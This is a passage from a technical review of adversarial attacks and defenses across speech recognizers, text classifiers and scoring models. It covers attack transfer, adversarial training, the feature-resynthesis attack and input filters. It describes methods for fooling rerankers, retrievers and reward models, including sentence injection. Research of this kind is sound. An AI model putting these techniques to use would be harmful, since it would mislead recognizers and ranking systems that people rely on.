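| Output type | One label per recording instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| Vocabulary | 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
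| Sequence length | Four words per recording instead of one | 4% |

Abdullah and colleagues expected the form of the input to affect transfer, because an image has two dimensions and sound has one. In their test, sound transferred better than images, so this factor can't explain why speech attacks transfer so badly. The test was unfair to images, because it laid out the 128 × 128 pixels in a single row and ran them through preprocessing designed for sound, which separated pixels that had been neighbours.

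In a separate test with ordinary digit classifiers, every targeted attack transferred, even when each pixel could change by at most 0.05. That result probably includes only attacks that had already worked on the surrogate, since Hummel and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by about five percentage points under the same limit.

Preprocessing uses fixed formulas to reduce the sound to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which leave out fine detail. According to Abdullah and colleagues, this smooths the boundaries between the network's outputs and makes the network harder to fool with an example from another model. Without preprocessing, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, because the attack adapted too closely to its surrogate, the model it was crafted against. With preprocessing, the number of steps did not affect the transfer rate.

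The paper measures this effect in recurrent networks but doesn't explain it in detail. One likely reason is that a small difference between two copies of the network early in a recording can grow as each passes its state forward.

When a speech recognizer labels every frame, an attack transfers only if the second model gives nearly all the frames the labels the attacker wants. If the attacker wants "cat" and the second model labels the first few frames "h", the transcript becomes "hat". If the model instead gives the whole recording one label, the attack may still work even if it fails on a few frames.

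A larger vocabulary means there are more wrong words the second copy could output. This may not explain all of the fall from 42% to 19%, because the copies trained on 30 words also agreed less often on unaltered recordings.

To transfer a four-word target phrase, an attack has to succeed on all four words in the same recording. Sentences are usually much longer, so Abdullah and colleagues expected real recognizers to resist targeted transfer almost completely. They also pointed out that developers are unlikely to remove this protection by accident, since a useful recognizer needs a large vocabulary and has to handle long sentences.

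These measurements come from tiny recognizers, and how well they explain large ones is uncertain. No attack transferred even when the researchers trained full-sized recognizers without a recurrent network. They attribute this to the models' size and the task's complexity, which would hide the effect of any single part.

### Recognizers pretrained by self-supervision

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) showed that some large speech recognizers do share targeted adversarial examples. They studied models that learn in two stages. In the first, self-supervised pretraining, the model learns to predict hidden parts of recordings that have no transcripts. In the second, it learns to transcribe speech using a smaller set of labelled recordings.

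Researchers altered 85 short LibriSpeech recordings and chose a target sentence of similar length for each. The attack lowered the combined loss of two surrogates, Wav2Vec2-Large and HuBERT-Large, over 10,000 steps. The researchers used a third model, Data2Vec-Base, to choose the best version along the way. The added sound had about 1/32 of the speech's amplitude.

Olivier and colleagues measured targeted success as 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence. A score of 60% therefore means that the transcript was roughly 60% right from the attacker's point of view, not that 60% of attacks produced the whole sentence. The table leaves out the three models used to craft the attack:

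| Recognizer | Self-supervised pretraining data | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-XLarge | Audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec-Large | Audiobooks | 66% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2-Base, two versions | Audiobooks | 53.9% and 55.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | Audiobooks | 50.7% | 100% |
| UniSpeech-Sat-Base | Audiobooks | 50.4% | 100% |
| WavLM-Base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
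| Wav2Vec2-Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| Four other recognizers | None | 5.9% to 7.5% | 63% to 91% |

Untargeted attacks, which only try to make the transcript wrong, transferred well to every model, including those without self-supervised pretraining. The earlier failures in speech therefore concern only attacks that try to produce a specific transcript.

Wav2Vec2 takes raw sound and has no recurrent network, so it lacks two of the six obstacles. But that can't fully explain the transfer, because the same design resisted it when Olivier and colleagues trained it from scratch. Targeted attacks from pretrained surrogates scored 4% to 8% on these models, compared with 25% to 46% on pretrained ones. The scores count matching characters instead of words, and two unrelated sentences would score about 15% to 20%. Attacks between two models trained from scratch scored 19% to 22%, barely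 above the level for unrelated sentences. The models trained from scratch were also less accurate, so the researchers tested pretrained models with similarly high error rates, and those were still vulnerable.

The proposed explanation for the result is how much the models' features overlap. Speech is redundant enough that a person can follow it after a filter has removed most frequencies, so two recognizers trained only to transcribe can learn to rely on different parts of the sound. Training a model to predict hidden audio rewards it for learning nearly everything in the recording. Two models trained this way should therefore have more features in common, including the non-robust ones that attacks exploit.

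Olivier and colleagues did not measure the overlap directly, and shared training data may also contribute to transfer. The attacks succeeded most often on models pretrained on the same kind of audiobooks as the surrogates, and only about 20% of the time on the two models pretrained on different data. Shared data alone is not enough for an attack to transfer, though, because three of the four resistant recognizers had also been trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks.

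Transfer also depended on the attack method. Developers often train networks with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Leaving dropout on while crafting the attack made the attack slower on the surrogate but much better on other pretrained models, and without dropout the attack did not transfer. Much like the random variations in the best image attacks, dropout prevents the search from relying on one exact network.

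*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggested that earlier speech attacks failed to transfer because they fitted DeepSpeech too closely. It cites CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in music. After its designers made it withstand random noise, the attack transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek, a commercial system. But music gives an attacker more room to hide changes than a quiet recording of speech does. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers still craft most audio adversarial examples on a single model, and that these transfer poorly.

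### Private systems built on public models

Many companies fine-tune a public recognizer, training it further on their own recordings. They may keep the result secret, but an attacker can download the original. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps an attacker fool the fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned four public models, including two versions of Whisper, on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then crafted untargeted attacks on the public versions without ever querying the fine-tuned models, and kept the added sound to no more than about 1/22 of the speech's amplitude.

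The attack raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Even in the mildest case, Whisper Large V3 Turbo in Polish, the rate reached 68.4%. The attack remained effective after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Whisper was trained on transcribed audio, so untargeted attacks can transfer from a public model to its fine-tuned versions even if the public model had no self-supervised pretraining. This is less surprising than transfer between unrelated models, because a fine-tuned recognizer starts as an exact copy of the public one.

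Training models on attacks crafted against the public model protected them well against those attacks, but less well when the attacker built a surrogate closer to the defended model. In one test, Nafez and colleagues let the attacker repeat their whole defense on different recordings and craft attacks against the resulting model. The defended models then had word error rates of 37% to 49%, compared with 17% to 33% under attacks crafted against the public model.

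Adversarial text can also transfer from one model to another. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a study in which attackers fooled an online service built on BERT with examples they had crafted on their own model. Transfer is also a risk for models that take in both speech and text, because developers often build them from pretrained parts.

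### Transfer between text classifiers

Adversarial text transfers between models at moderate rates, and more easily when the networks are similar. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (2020) tested an attack that replaces words with synonyms on classifiers of news reports. The transfer rate was 45% between LSTMs, 39% between an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, 35% between an LSTM and a convolutional network, and 19% between an LSTM and BERT.

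Other studies report different measures:

| Study | Surrogate | Unseen model | Result on the unseen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LimeAttack* | BERT | Convolutional network | Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 58.5% |
| *LimeAttack* | BERT | LSTM | Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 58.4% |
| *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* | Bidirectional LSTM | BERT | Accuracy of 59% to 77% on three collections |
| *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* | BERT | Bidirectional LSTM | Accuracy of 50% to 79% on three collections |
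| *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers* | LSTM | BERT | Accuracy fell by 14% to 51% |

*LimeAttack* (2023) replaces words in film reviews. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) uses a word-substitution scheme that often transfers better than others. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) uses phrases that each mislead the classifier on many texts. Phrases crafted on one collection of film reviews also lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different collection by 18% to 34%.

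*Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) reports success rates above 80% when adversarial examples crafted against BERT are tested on a convolutional network, and vice versa. These rates are far higher than those in the other studies. The studies differ in their texts, attacks and ways of counting success, so they don't support a single typical rate.

An obstacle specific to text is that models split it into pieces differently, as *SEP-Attack* (2026) points out. One model may store a rare synonym as a single piece while another splits it into three, so the same replacement can give the two models quite different inputs. *SEP-Attack* crafts its texts on several surrogate models together and keeps those most likely to transfer, much as image attacks do.

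Transfer between text classifiers can look stronger than it is when an attack changes the meaning of the text. If an attack actually makes a review negative, as with TextFooler's "sappy motorbike", any good classifier will label it negative, so the example transfers without revealing a weakness in any model. A fair measurement would include only altered texts that people still label the same way as the originals.

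Attacks on structured data partly avoid this problem. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested language models that classify records of network traffic. Examples crafted on logistic regression fooled them 50.5% of the time on average, about as often as examples crafted on a model built from decision trees. A simple linear model can therefore be a useful surrogate for a large language model, which extends Papernot and colleagues' results on digits to a very different pair of models.

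### A different weakness or a harder target

If speech recognizers had a different kind of weakness from image classifiers, their adversarial examples should transfer poorly even when the attacker's goal is simple. Olivier and colleagues tested this by making the attacker's goal easier for speech and harder for images.

For speech, researchers trained five small recognizers and tried only to add the word "But" to the start of the correct transcript. This transferred 18% of the time on average, while attempts to dictate whole sentences to ordinary recognizers had transferred 0% of the time. For images, the same researchers attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier and tried to dictate the order of its most probable labels, such as "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. When they chose only the top label, the attack transferred more than 30% of the time. As they specified more of the ranking, the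 transfer rate fell towards 10%, which they consider no better than chance. The attack still worked more than 95% of the time on the classifier they had attacked.

The six-factor study also supports this. If each spoken digit had a 42% chance of transferring, independently of the others, all four digits in a sequence would transfer 3% of the time. The measured rate was 4%, so the longer target alone could explain the drop. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives a chance of about two in a million.

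Even the effects of preprocessing and the recurrent network seem to depend on the target. The version of the recognizer that returned a single label kept both parts, yet 99% of attacks on it transferred. Preprocessing and the recurrent network hindered transfer only when the attacker also had to control the output frame by frame. This is strong evidence that the output format matters more than the sound itself, at least in small recognizers and when the loudness of the change is not strictly limited.

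A harder target doesn't explain every failure to transfer. Attacks that changed one word transferred only 18% of the time, far less often than attacks that changed the single label of a small recognizer. Ordinary gradient attacks on pen paths also transferred poorly, although they only needed to produce a wrong character. Ten-step gradient attacks on photographs transferred poorly too, but better attacks largely solved the problem for images. Researchers have put less work into transferable attacks on pen paths or speech, so the low rates there may partly reflect weak attacks.

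Poor transfer is also weak evidence that a model is secure. Targeted examples did not transfer between separately trained copies of DeepSpeech, yet Carlini and Wagner succeeded in all 1,000 of their direct attacks on it. Two recognizers can be equally vulnerable and still need different changes to the input to produce the same sentence.

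## Whether adversarial training works outside images

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defense for image classifiers. If speech and text models have the same weakness as image classifiers, adversarial training should protect them about as well.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average loss small after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

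minimize over θ: average of [ maximum over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for a training input, y for its correct answer and δ for the attacker's change. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the software approximates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Attack the current network on a batch of training inputs.
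2. Compute the loss on the attacked inputs, using the original correct answers.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss, and go back to step 1 with a new batch.

The software has to attack again each time because the network has changed and old adversarial examples may no longer fool it.

Nafez and colleagues show that when the change to each input number is capped at a small ε, the inner maximum is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. In the earlier three-pixel example, with a cap of 0.1, the extra term is the attacker's rise of 0.115. Training can reduce this term only by making the network less sensitive to all the pixels.

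Adversarial training can be no better than the search it uses to find adversarial examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers using one gradient step per image for this search, which takes little computation. When pixel changes were capped at 4 levels out of 255, the basic one-step method left 61.6% accuracy under attack. With a larger cap, the network learned to resist the one-step attack but nothing stronger, and accuracy under attack fell to zero, although the network still did well on unaltered images.

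A better search for adversarial examples takes more steps, and each step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned the speech recognizer Whisper medium with ten attack steps per recording, one epoch on 30 hours of speech took 2.9 hours, about seven times as long as the 0.4 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

### What it costs on images

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defended image classifiers using AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Testing with only one attack can overstate a model's robustness. In the one-step study, a classifier that scored 51.3% under projected gradient descent scored 42.4% under AutoAttack.

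Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. This table shows the most robust model for each collection of images, and the best ordinary model for comparison:

| Images | Cap per pixel | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
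| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 percentage points since Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017. But changes that most people would hardly notice still cause the best defended classifier to misclassify a quarter of the images. It also makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images as the best ordinary classifier.

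Some of that gap comes from comparing different network designs. When Bunzel matched each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 matches are often approximate because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

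All three record holders date from 2024, the latest year in Bunzel's data, so newer models outside the leaderboard may do better. They also use MeanSparse, an extra step applied after training, so adversarial training isn't the only reason for their results. Progress has also required a lot of training data. One RobustBench model was trained on 100 million additional synthetic images to reach 58.5% accuracy under attack.

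### Searching over words

In text, the first difficulty is finding the inner maximum. A 20-word review can have about 10¹⁹ versions, and the search would have to be repeated for every review each time the parameters changed. Using 1,000 queries on one review is practical for an attacker, but a defender has to attack every text in the training set.

One solution is to attack the embeddings instead of the words. Projected gradient descent can then change the numbers within a small radius, just as it changes pixels. This is fast, but the resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any word. In the invented embeddings used earlier, "poor" was (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and "fine" was (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), which are about 0.55 apart. Training within a radius of 0.3 around "poor" protects against many vectors that no attacker can type, but doesn't reach "fine". A radius of 0.6 includes "fine", but also trains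 the classifier to treat the two words alike.

The other solution is to train on texts with real substitutions, found by a fast version of an attack such as HotFlip. These are inputs the network could actually receive, but they include only the kind of substitution that this attack makes. The attack can also change a text's meaning. If it replaces "riveting" with "baffling" and the training label stays positive, the network learns to ignore a difference that matters to readers.

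### The text scoring study

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, compared both solutions on models that give texts a score instead of a label. They used three types:

- A retriever searches millions of passages for those whose embeddings lie closest to the embedding of a query.
- A reranker reads the query together with each candidate passage and sorts the candidates.
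- A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

Failures are easy to recognize when a model scores texts. An irrelevant passage should not rank first, and an answer that people rejected should not score higher than the one they chose. The attacker starts with a text that should score lower than another, so nobody has to judge whether an altered review is still positive, as they would in sentiment classification.

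Besides HotFlip, Tamber and colleagues tried crude edits, which insert, delete or swap characters and words, and a method that uses a language model to generate replacements that fit the context. These attacks could make up to 512 edits, testing 256 candidate texts at each step. The researchers also tried injection, which inserts an unrelated sentence or a copy of the query without changing the original words.

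For training, they made one edit to each text and penalized the model if the edited text scored higher than the original. The penalty is the square of the increase, so a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 costs 0.25 and a fall costs nothing. The embedding version took a single gradient step within a fixed radius and added the resulting loss to the ordinary one. These are the results for the reranker, a model with 600 million parameters:

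| Training | Crude edits needed | HotFlip edits needed | Context-based edits needed | Sentence injection succeeds | Ranking quality, ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Crude edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| HotFlip edits | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Embedding changes | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Injection | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
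| All four combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

The numbers of edits are averages, with a failed attack counted as 512, so a higher number means a more robust model. A sentence injection succeeds if it raises the score of a relevant passage at all.

Training on real substitutions worked better here than training on embedding changes. It nearly tripled the number of HotFlip edits an attacker needed, while embedding training raised it by less than a quarter. The comparison is a little unfair to embedding training, which used a single gradient step, a weak search method in the image results. The order was less clear on the retriever. Embedding training protected it better against crude edits than HotFlip training did, and neither helped much against a HotFlip attack, which needed 16 edits before training and 17 or 18 after.

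Training against one attack that edits words also protected against others, but mostly not against injection. The reranker trained on crude edits was slightly easier to fool with an injected sentence than the one without adversarial training. Training on injections nearly eliminated successful injections but made the reranker easier to attack in all three other ways. For the three-billion-parameter reward model, however, injection training increased the number of HotFlip edits it withstood from 94 to 142, more than embedding training did.

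Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, but most editing attacks still worked eventually. HotFlip fooled the reranker trained with the combined methods 94.5% of the time within 512 edits, compared with 97.9% before training. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller attack budget would have made the models look much safer than they are.

Few of these texts would pass for normal writing. In one example, 40 HotFlip swaps turned half of a passage about trees into gibberish, and a retriever then ranked it first for a question about caffeine. The study therefore measures how much obvious damage to a text a model can withstand, whereas image research uses small changes that people don't notice. Injection is closer to a practical threat, since an advertiser could easily add a readable sentence to a web page.

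Unlike the image classifiers, the text models didn't get worse at their ordinary tasks, and several improved. Part of the reason is that Tamber and colleagues aimed for the training strength with the lowest loss on ordinary texts, which rules out the severe training that reduces image classifiers' accuracy. This choice may also explain why the gains in robustness were modest.

They then used the reward models to train chatbots. A chatbot in training behaves somewhat like an attacker, because it keeps adjusting its answers to whatever raises the score. Another language model compared answers from chatbots trained with defended and undefended reward models. In one setting, it rated the chatbot with the defended reward model better in 46% of comparisons and the other better in 39%. The difference is small but statistically significant, and the defended reward model had not been trained against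 this kind of attacker.

These results come from scoring models, not text classifiers. The retriever is a BERT model, and the training methods would work unchanged on a classifier, but a classifier's label might be easier or harder to change than a ranking.

### Speech recognizers under direct attack

Sound can change in small steps, so adversarial training can be applied to speech recognizers in the same way as to image classifiers. For the fine-tuned recognizers that Nafez and colleagues had attacked, adversarial training cut the average word error rate from 92.6% to 42.8% under attacks crafted on the public models, but raised the error rate on unaltered speech from 16.4% to 20.3%.

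That is a real improvement, but a transcript with 43 errors per 100 words is of little use. Nafez and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the number of possible outputs. Whisper chooses among more than 50,000 word pieces at every step of a long transcript, and adversarial training tries to protect each choice against every permitted change. The image results offer some support, since the best accuracy under attack is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. But accuracy is higher on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on CIFAR-100, although the ImageNet attacks were limited to smaller changes, so the number of options can't be the only factor.

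They therefore tried a narrower form of training, using attacks crafted on the fixed public model instead of on the recognizer being trained. Suppose the public model's gradient is positive for every pixel in the three-pixel example. An attack crafted on that model brightens all three pixels by 0.1, which raises the second model's loss by only 0.055. Training against this attack reduces that increase but can leave the worst-case increase of 0.115 almost unchanged.

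The results for Whisper medium in Polish follow this pattern:

| Training | WER, unaltered speech | WER, attack crafted on the public model | WER, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | Not reported |
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | 57.0% |
| Training on attacks against the public model | 11.0% | 22.4% | 65.8% |
| TransferBreaker, the full method | 12.0% | 24.2% | 57.5% |

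Training only on the expected attack halved the error rate under that attack but raised it by almost nine points under a white-box attack. The full method adds attacks that combine gradients from the recognizer and the public model. It also penalizes the recognizer when its internal representation of an attacked recording moves away from the public model's representation of the original. These changes reversed the increase in error under the white-box attack, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

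In the white-box test, standard adversarial training left word error rates between 54.1% and 61.6% across the two recognizers and two languages, so an attacker who knows the parameters can still ruin most transcripts. Defended image classifiers have done better, although accuracy on single labels is hard to compare with word errors in whole sentences.

### An attack on learned speech features

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports much lower error rates for adversarially trained recognizers, but it also describes a new attack that nearly cancels the benefit. The attack takes the recording apart and puts it back together slightly differently, whereas ordinary attacks add a faint signal to it.

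An encoder called WavLM-Large first turns the recording into a sequence of features, which are lists of numbers that describe the speech sounds in each short stretch of audio. The attack changes these numbers a little. A vocoder, a network that generates sound from such features, then produces a new recording:

x' = V( E(x) + δ )

E is the encoder, V is the vocoder, and the overall size of δ is limited to 10% of that of the original features. The attacker calculates the gradient through the recognizer and the vocoder back to δ, and takes 50 steps that make the correct transcript less probable. The loss also penalizes extra high-frequency energy and features that jitter from moment to moment, because both make the result sound artificial. Attacking each recording takes about ten seconds on one graphics card.

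The researchers crafted every attack on an undefended copy of Whisper small. They then played the same altered LibriSpeech recordings to that model and to four adversarially trained versions of it. These are the word error rates:

| Attack | Undefended | Ordinary adversarial training | Three variants of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% | 5.70–5.86% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.06% | 8.69% | 8.13–9.80% |
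| The same with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20% | 16.85–16.98% |
| Momentum and averaged gradients | 78.84% | 30.29% | 30.91–39.14% |
| *Muting Whisper* | 99.52% | 6.11% | 5.94–6.09% |
| SlothSpeech | 39.50% | 9.38% | 8.71–9.38% |
| Feature attack | 75.43% | 71.26% | 67.23–70.63% |

SlothSpeech is an attack designed to slow a recognizer down. The same experiment also covered input filters, a separate kind of defense.

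In the second row, adversarial training cut the error rate under projected gradient descent from 61.06% to 8.69%, close to the rate for unaltered speech. But the attacker had no access to the defended models, so the 8.69% shows how well attacks on the undefended model transfer to a defended one, and transfer can fail for reasons unrelated to security. The version with momentum and averaged gradients, which researchers designed to transfer better, is not much stronger on the undefended model, yet it caused more than three times as many errors on the defended one. The result for *Muting Whisper* is even weaker evidence of security, because an attacker could train a new sound on the defended model.

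So the low figures don't establish white-box robustness, and the white-box results from Nafez and colleagues suggest that it would be much weaker. But they used different recognizers, languages and noise limits, so their 54% to 62% is not an estimate for these models.

The feature attack reached 71.26% without any knowledge of the defended model, so an attacker with that knowledge should be able to do at least as well.

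Poor speech quality from the vocoder is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 71% error rate. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that attacks the recognizer and kept only the penalties on sound quality, the error rate was 6.6%, about two points above the rate for the original recordings. This is close to a test of resynthesis alone, though the penalties still adjusted the features. The 6.6% also appears to be for the undefended model, and a defended one might do slightly worse on a vocoder's output.

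Ten volunteers could still understand the attacked recordings, transcribing them with a word error rate of 5.47%, about as well as Whisper small transcribes clean ones. They judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals when they heard both, and found no noticeable distortion in 92% when they heard only the altered one. The panel was small, but automatic quality scores were consistent with their judgments. On one of these measures, where higher is better, the originals scored 3.71. The feature attack, which defeats adversarial training, scored 3.53, and projected gradient descent scored 3.09.

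The pattern held for Mandarin, where the researchers counted wrong characters instead of words. Adversarial training reduced the error rate under projected gradient descent from 69% to 15%, but under the feature attack only from 72% to 67%. In a small trial with 100 English recordings from three speakers, the attack also worked when the recordings were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a smartphone microphone. The error rate was 78%, compared with 7% for unaltered recordings played the same way.

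### Why the training misses it

The likely reason is how adversarial training defines a small change. On sound, it covers recordings in which every sample is close to the matching sample in the original. A vocoder generates every sample afresh, so the new waveform can differ greatly from the original while sounding almost the same, just as shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many of its numbers without changing the picture. The feature attack probably produces recordings far outside the range the defended recognizers were trained on. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* doesn't state the perturbation budget used in that training, so we can't tell how far outside they are.

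Tamura and colleagues' temporal editing of pen paths exploits the same gap.

Image classifiers trained to resist one kind of attack can also remain vulnerable to others. Mądry's digit network resisted many small changes to an image but could be fooled by a few large ones. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes that training on examples from particular attacks can overfit a network to those attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from the RobustBench ranking for attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The name suggests that this is the accuracy a model loses when the attacker can choose a different distance measure.

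Speech, text and image models therefore fail in a similar way after adversarial training, which is some evidence for a shared weakness. The training makes a model less sensitive to the changes it was trained on, but protects it inconsistently against others. The size of the benefit varies more between the three. Image classifiers gain the most robustness but lose accuracy, speech recognizers remain highly vulnerable to white-box attacks, and text models gain a little robustness with almost no loss of accuracy.

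A defender could add the feature attack to training, as Tamber and colleagues did with injected sentences. At ten seconds per recording, one pass through 10,000 recordings would take about 28 hours on one graphics card. Tamber and colleagues' results suggest that this would work against the feature attack, but that the recognizer might still fail against other ways of altering speech that the training didn't include.

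## Whether input filters and attack detectors carry over

Many adversarial examples are fragile. For example, faint random noise destroyed the phrases in Carlini and Wagner's first attack on speech. A defender can exploit this without retraining the model by filtering every input first. The defender can also run the model on both the original and the filtered input and raise an alarm if the outputs differ. Small changes rarely affect the output for an ordinary input, so its two outputs should match.

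Image researchers tried filters such as JPEG compression, cropping, rotation and rounding, but attackers who knew about the filters defeated most of them. Rounding can seem effective at first because it stalls gradient attacks, as thresholding can on images of digits. If a filter rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found a way around filters that hide the gradient without removing the model's weakness, and *WaveGuard* describes it. The attacker uses the real filter to compute the model's output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The simplest approximation, called the straight-through estimator, treats the filter as if it returned its input unchanged. If a filter acts at random, the attacker can average over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.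 Rounding gave Hummel and colleagues' digits only limited protection, even from an attack that did not account for it.

### Five filters for speech

*WaveGuard* tests whether filters work better on speech than on images. It compares the transcripts of a recording before and after filtering. For DeepSpeech, it raises an alarm when the share of characters that differ exceeds a threshold of between 32% and 48%, depending on the filter. In one case, an attacked recording was transcribed as "hey google", but four of the five filters restored the original sentence, "this is no place for you".

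Three of the filters are simple:

- Resampling reduces the recording from 16,000 samples a second to 6,000 and then fills in the gaps.
- Rounding stores each sample with 6 bits instead of 16, which leaves 64 possible values.
- Shelf filtering turns down the highest and lowest frequencies.

The other two rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion keeps only the strength of 80 frequency bands in each frame and estimates a new waveform from them. Linear predictive coding describes each 25-millisecond stretch as the settings of a simple model of the vocal tract, then feeds noise through that model to produce new speech.

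The researchers attacked 100 recordings with methods that took no account of the filters. They then designed an adaptive attack on DeepSpeech, which searches for an added sound δ that minimizes

CTC loss(x + δ, target phrase) + CTC loss(g(x + δ), target phrase)

where g is the filter. The added sound could peak at up to 500, on the scale where samples run to 32,767, and the program lowered that limit each time the attack succeeded. The table shows how often the detector correctly told attacked recordings from unaltered ones. Guessing would give 50%.

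| Filter | Targeted attacks that ignore the filter | Universal attack that ignores the filter | Adaptive attack | Average peak of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100% | 88% | 50% | 342 |
| Rounding | 95–99% | 88% | 50% | 215 |
| Shelf filtering | 99.5–100% | 86% | 50% | 92 |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 92% | 95.5% | 500 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 83% | 86% | 500 |

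All five filters worked well until the attacker took them into account. The three simple ones then became useless. With shelf filtering, the attack hardly had to be louder than the peak of 81 that fooled the undefended recognizer. Attacked recordings tended to change less under the three simple filters than ordinary speech did.

Mel inversion and linear predictive coding were harder to defeat. Within the limit of 500, the attack never made the filtered recording produce the exact target phrase. With much louder changes, whose peaks averaged 2,461 and 2,167, the attack made both detectors no better than chance. Those peaks are about a sixth and a seventh of the speech's peak, so people would probably notice the changes. But the attack limited only the peak and did not use masking, which might hide part of such a sound.

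The result for linear predictive coding also depended on how well the attacker approximated the gradient. With the straight-through estimator, the detector still caught every attack when the added sound could peak at 16,000, about half the maximum. The detector failed at a peak of about 2,167 once the researchers wrote a version of the filter with a usable gradient, so testing only the first attack would have greatly overstated the filter's robustness.

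### Whether a transcript makes the difference

*WaveGuard* attributes the extra distortion to the need to preserve a whole transcript instead of a single label, but its results only partly support this. All five filters protected the same recognizer and required the attacker to preserve the same kinds of phrases, yet three failed against fairly quiet sounds. Transcript length can't explain that difference. What each filter removes seems to matter more. A small change can survive resampling, but it survives linear predictive coding only if it alters the description of the vocal tract, which carries the speech sounds. A long transcript may still make the attack harder. Researchers could measure this effect by putting the same filter in front of a recognizer that returns one label per recording.

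An earlier speech detector, by Yang and colleagues, relied even more directly on time. It compared the transcript of the first part of a recording with the beginning of the full transcript, expecting that cutting a recording short would disrupt an attack. According to *WaveGuard*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) fooled this detector every time with little added sound, by including shortened recordings in the attack's loss. Yang and colleagues had tested their own adaptive attack, but it was too weak.

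*WaveGuard* tested its two stronger filters against an adaptive attack designed by the same researchers who proposed the defense, so those results call for caution. Another attacker might work directly on the features that such filters preserve, much as the feature attack did against adversarially trained recognizers.

### Neural audio codecs

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, studied neural audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound, as a newer kind of filter that also rebuilds speech. A codec's encoder turns the recording into features, and the codec replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a learned list called a codebook. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, a third approximates what is left after that, and so on. A decoder then generates sound from the sum of the chosen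 entries.

Suppose a feature has the value 0.83 and an attacker raises it to 0.86. The first codebook contains 0, 0.5 and 1, the second contains −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the third contains −0.06, −0.03, 0, 0.03 and 0.06. (Real features are lists of numbers, but the principle is the same.)

| Codebooks used | Result for 0.83 | Result for 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

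A codec with one or two codebooks removes the attacker's change but also loses detail that the recognizer may need, while a codec with three keeps both. A moderate number of codebooks should therefore work best, and Prescott and colleagues often found that it did when the attacker did not account for the codec.

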